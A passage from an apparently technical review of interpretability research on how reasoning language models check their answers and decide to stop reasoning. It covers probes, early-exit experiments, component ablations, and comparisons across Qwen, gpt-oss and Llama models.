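Probes carry over well between GSM8K and MATH, but a probe trained on GSM8K does little better than chance (0.5) on logic questions. The 0.81 on AIME in the bottom row is surprising because that probe does worse on its own dataset, but the AIME test has only 30 problems. Probes generally scored higher on larger models, reaching over 0.9 on AIME with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

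The probes are also fairly well calibrated. When a well-calibrated probe gives a group of answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them are correct. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across the six models and four datasets. QwQ-32B, the model trained with reinforcement learning, doesn't stand out, with gaps from 0.03 to 0.13.

These probes may not pick up a check. Most of a model's attempts at an easy problem will be right, so a probe that detected only how easy a problem was could do well without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In Countdown, the model's verdict has to differ between right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would control for difficulty, at least for problems where the model produced both.

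A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues used a probe on hidden states from before the model had written its answer to predict whether that answer would be right. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79% near the end of the chunk and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way in. These early predictions can't come from comparing a written candidate with anything, because the model hasn't written one yet. Accuracy is also a poor measure for this dataset because about 77% of the answers are correct, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would almost match the peak.

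Zhang and colleagues found that probes worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has not learned to write long reasoning, than on the reasoning model. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens a model's ability to check itself. But the two models also produced very different text. The reasoning model had usually written several attempts before its final answer, and agreement between those attempts might also help a probe.

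In their most practical experiment, they ended R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning as soon as the probe gave an answer at least a 90% chance of being correct. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6%, and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 85%, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy was 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers lowered accuracy much more for a similar reduction in tokens.

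Later work supports the observation that models reason for too long. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, trained Qwen3-4B to end its reasoning once its answer was stable. On 500 MATH problems, this cut token use by 40% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, also use hidden states to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

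The Countdown model normally stops searching once it accepts a candidate. A general reasoning model, however, may contain a usable signal that its answer is right and still keep writing for another page. So even if it detects correct answers in a similar way, it must connect that signal to its behaviour differently.

### What makes a model stop

A 2026 forum post investigates that connection in Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. The author first measured when the answer is settled by cutting the model's reasoning at various points, adding the words "The final answer is", and finding the earliest point from which the forced answer was correct and stayed correct. On GSM8K problems, that point came about a third or a half of the way through the reasoning (the post gives both figures). Accuracy collapsed when the author substituted reasoning from a different problem, so the model needed its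 own reasoning up to that point.

To find out why the model doesn't stop there, the author took the sentence where it eventually states its final answer and inserted it into the middle of the reasoning. The author then checked whether the most likely next token was the one that ends the reasoning.

| Sentence inserted | Model would stop |
|---|---|
| Its own correct answer, after the answer is settled | 94% |
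| Its own correct answer, before the answer is settled | 16% |
| Same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| Answer to a different problem | 19% |
| Sentence that doesn't state an answer | 0% |

This test is much closer to the Countdown verdict than a probe is. Changing the number while keeping the wording the same lowers the chance that Qwen3-1.7B stops from 94% to 8%. The author concludes that the model compares the stated answer with one it has already computed internally. If so, the target of this comparison isn't in the prompt.

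A simpler possibility is that the model compares two written numbers, as the consistency heads do in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study. By the time the answer is settled, the model may well have written it somewhere in its working. Using only traces where the correct number doesn't appear before the splice could distinguish the two explanations. If the model still stopped for that number and not for others, the internal answer would be a much better explanation.

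The author also split the stopping token's score into contributions from each component. The MLP in layer 27 of 28 supplied about 40%, and the top eight components, mostly MLPs, supplied 71%. Attention heads contributed very little. When the author removed the top four MLPs at the ends of sentences, the model could no longer stop, but its text remained coherent.

Copying the hidden state from the real stopping point to an earlier sentence made the model stop about 99% of the time. A state taken late enough already contains the decision, which makes this result less surprising. The comparison with steering is more useful. No single direction made the model stop at an ordinary point in its reasoning, and the best one had only about 20% of the effect of copying the full state. In the Countdown model, by contrast, adding one direction to several layers produced "Yes, we got it!" in at least some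 puzzles.

The post reports the same late-layer mechanism in Qwen3-8B and in Magistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from a different developer, but gives no figures for either. Replication in a second model family would be valuable if it holds up, but so far it is only a claim in a forum post, and other researchers should check it before anyone relies heavily on it.

### How heads can act through later MLPs

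Attention heads have the main role in the Countdown study, whereas late MLPs have it in the stopping study. The two findings are compatible because they come from different measurements. The stopping study breaks its score down into each component's direct contribution, while the Countdown study uses ablation, which also captures a component's effects through later layers.

Suppose a head writes 1 unit in some direction when two numbers match. This direction doesn't affect the score directly, but a neuron in a later layer responds to it and adds 4 to the score.

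| | Head | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the score | 0 | 4 |
| Drop in the score when removed | 4 | 4 |

By the first measure, the head does nothing. By the second, it matters as much as the neuron.

Something like this must happen in Qwen3-1.7B. The model decides whether to stop at the end of the sentence, a few tokens after the number. An MLP works only on its own position, so the late MLPs can use the number only if attention heads have moved it, or the result of a comparison, to the end of the sentence. The splicing test shows that the number makes a large difference, so some heads must be essential even though their direct contribution is small. The post doesn't establish which heads these are, or whether they are few or many.

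The Countdown model has part of such a chain, since its three layer-17 heads activate the valid vectors, but removing those vectors leaves its verdict mostly intact. In Qwen3-1.7B, just four MLPs seem indispensable. It isn't clear whether this is a real difference between the models, because the Qwen3-1.7B result comes from removing whole MLP layers, with thousands of neurons each, while Lee and colleagues removed 50 or 100 neurons per layer in the Countdown model.

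Distilled R1 models also have middle-layer attention heads that look relevant. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports that some of these heads closely follow the reasoning as it progresses, and that attention paths from the answer often end at words associated with reflection. Both findings concern only attention patterns.

### Checking moves in the Tower of Hanoi

The largest reasoning model in this line of work is gpt-oss 120b, which OpenAI released with open weights alongside gpt-oss 20b. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (ICML 2026) studies both models on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. In the original puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Both models solved about 95% of the problems when set to reason at length.

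The researchers found six common patterns in the models' reasoning, including systematic search and a more strategic, human-like approach. Within the strategic episodes, they edited the model's checks of its own work, correcting some wrong checks and corrupting some right ones. Both kinds of edit changed the accuracy of the final solution, so the written checks do influence the answer. Nobody has yet tested this in Countdown by swapping one verdict for another.

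The researchers then looked for the components involved in verification. These models are mixtures of experts, in which each MLP layer consists of many separate networks (the experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a given component, and found a sparse set of experts with strong effects on verification. They could also make the model start verifying by combining these experts' outputs.

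This fits the stopping study in that experts are MLPs, and it fits the Countdown study in that a small part of the network has a large effect. But making a model check its work is different from determining the result of the check. The Countdown model writes a verdict after every attempt whatever happens in layer 17, and the three heads affect which verdict it writes. The experts in gpt-oss could control whether the model checks, while other components determine the result. If an expert determined the result, changing its output should make the model accept illegal moves or reject legal ones.

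### Heads that compare a position with a goal

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* describes the closest large-scale parallel to the three layer-17 heads, although it studies a model that doesn't do long reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on a task unrelated to correctness. (The title refers to counting down to the end of a text, not to the number puzzle.) The model was asked to write sentences of a set length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope", so it had to compare its current position with a number in the prompt.

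They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the requested length and copied the hidden state at the length token from the shorter-length run into the longer-length run. The model then tended to end its sentence early. This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 of 80, so later positions must read the length from that token by layer 18. In that layer, only three heads (L18H24, L18H28 and L18H30) carried much information from the token. One is most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one at the end.

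The researchers also examined how the heads make the comparison. In the query-key step that determines where these heads attend, the keys represented the goal length and the queries the current position. For two of the three heads, the match was best when the position and goal length were about equal; the third responded to longer goals earlier on. The matching account of Countdown lacks this kind of evidence.

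The same heads also work when the prompt gives no length. If a text contains several random strings of equal length, the model uses that length to predict when the next one will end. The researchers copied hidden states from the ends of 10- to 24-character strings into texts with strings of 30 to 50 characters, and the model then predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. In ordinary text, they found the heads' signal near the ends of DNA sequences, table cells and tweets quoted in news articles, among other things. They also point out that an earlier study by Gurnee and colleagues found the same arrangement of keys and queries in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses it to decide when to break a line.

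The causal evidence mostly concerns layer 18 as a whole. The researchers picked out the three heads by the size of their outputs and didn't remove them individually. Still, the study shows that a model with 70 billion parameters can use a few heads to compare a running value with a goal. This makes the small group of heads in the Countdown model less likely to be just a result of that model's size.

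The three heads in Llama-3.1-70B are also in the same group of eight heads that share keys. The Countdown model has 16 heads per layer in two such groups, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, so heads 10, 11 and 14 should all be in the second. This resemblance may be a coincidence, since three heads chosen at random from one layer of the Countdown model would share a group one time in five.

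### Function, type of component and circuit

Whether larger models have "the same mechanism" depends on how closely the mechanisms have to match. Two models could share a function, meaning that both distinguish right candidates from wrong ones and act on the difference. They could also perform that function with the same types of component, using heads that compare an answer with a reference and MLPs that respond to the result. Or they could have the same circuit, with corresponding heads that read the same information and pass the same signal to corresponding neurons.

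| Evidence | Function | Type of component |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 14B model | Compares candidates with a target in the prompt | Target-attending heads, but hundreds of them |
| Zhang and colleagues, six models | Hidden states predict correctness, but the models use this poorly | Not studied |
| Forum post, Qwen3-1.7B | Stops when the stated answer fits its reasoning | Late MLPs, with unidentified heads before them |
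| *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, gpt-oss | Checks influence the final answer | MLP experts |
| *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Llama 70B | Compares a position with a goal, without judging correctness | Three heads in one layer |

The evidence for a shared function is good because it covers several model families and includes interventions as well as probes, though each study measures a somewhat different function. The evidence for a shared type of component is suggestive. Researchers found heads and MLPs in every model where they looked for them, but all transformers have both, so this means little unless the heads also do the same thing. Only the Llama study shows in detail how heads in a large model compare two quantities, and those heads don't check answers.

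No study has shown that a larger reasoning model contains the same circuit. Lee and colleagues come closest with the 14B model, but they matched its neurons by the words those neurons promote and its heads by the positions they attend to. They did not show that any of its heads computes what L17H10, L17H11 or L17H14 computes, and what those three heads compute is still unknown.
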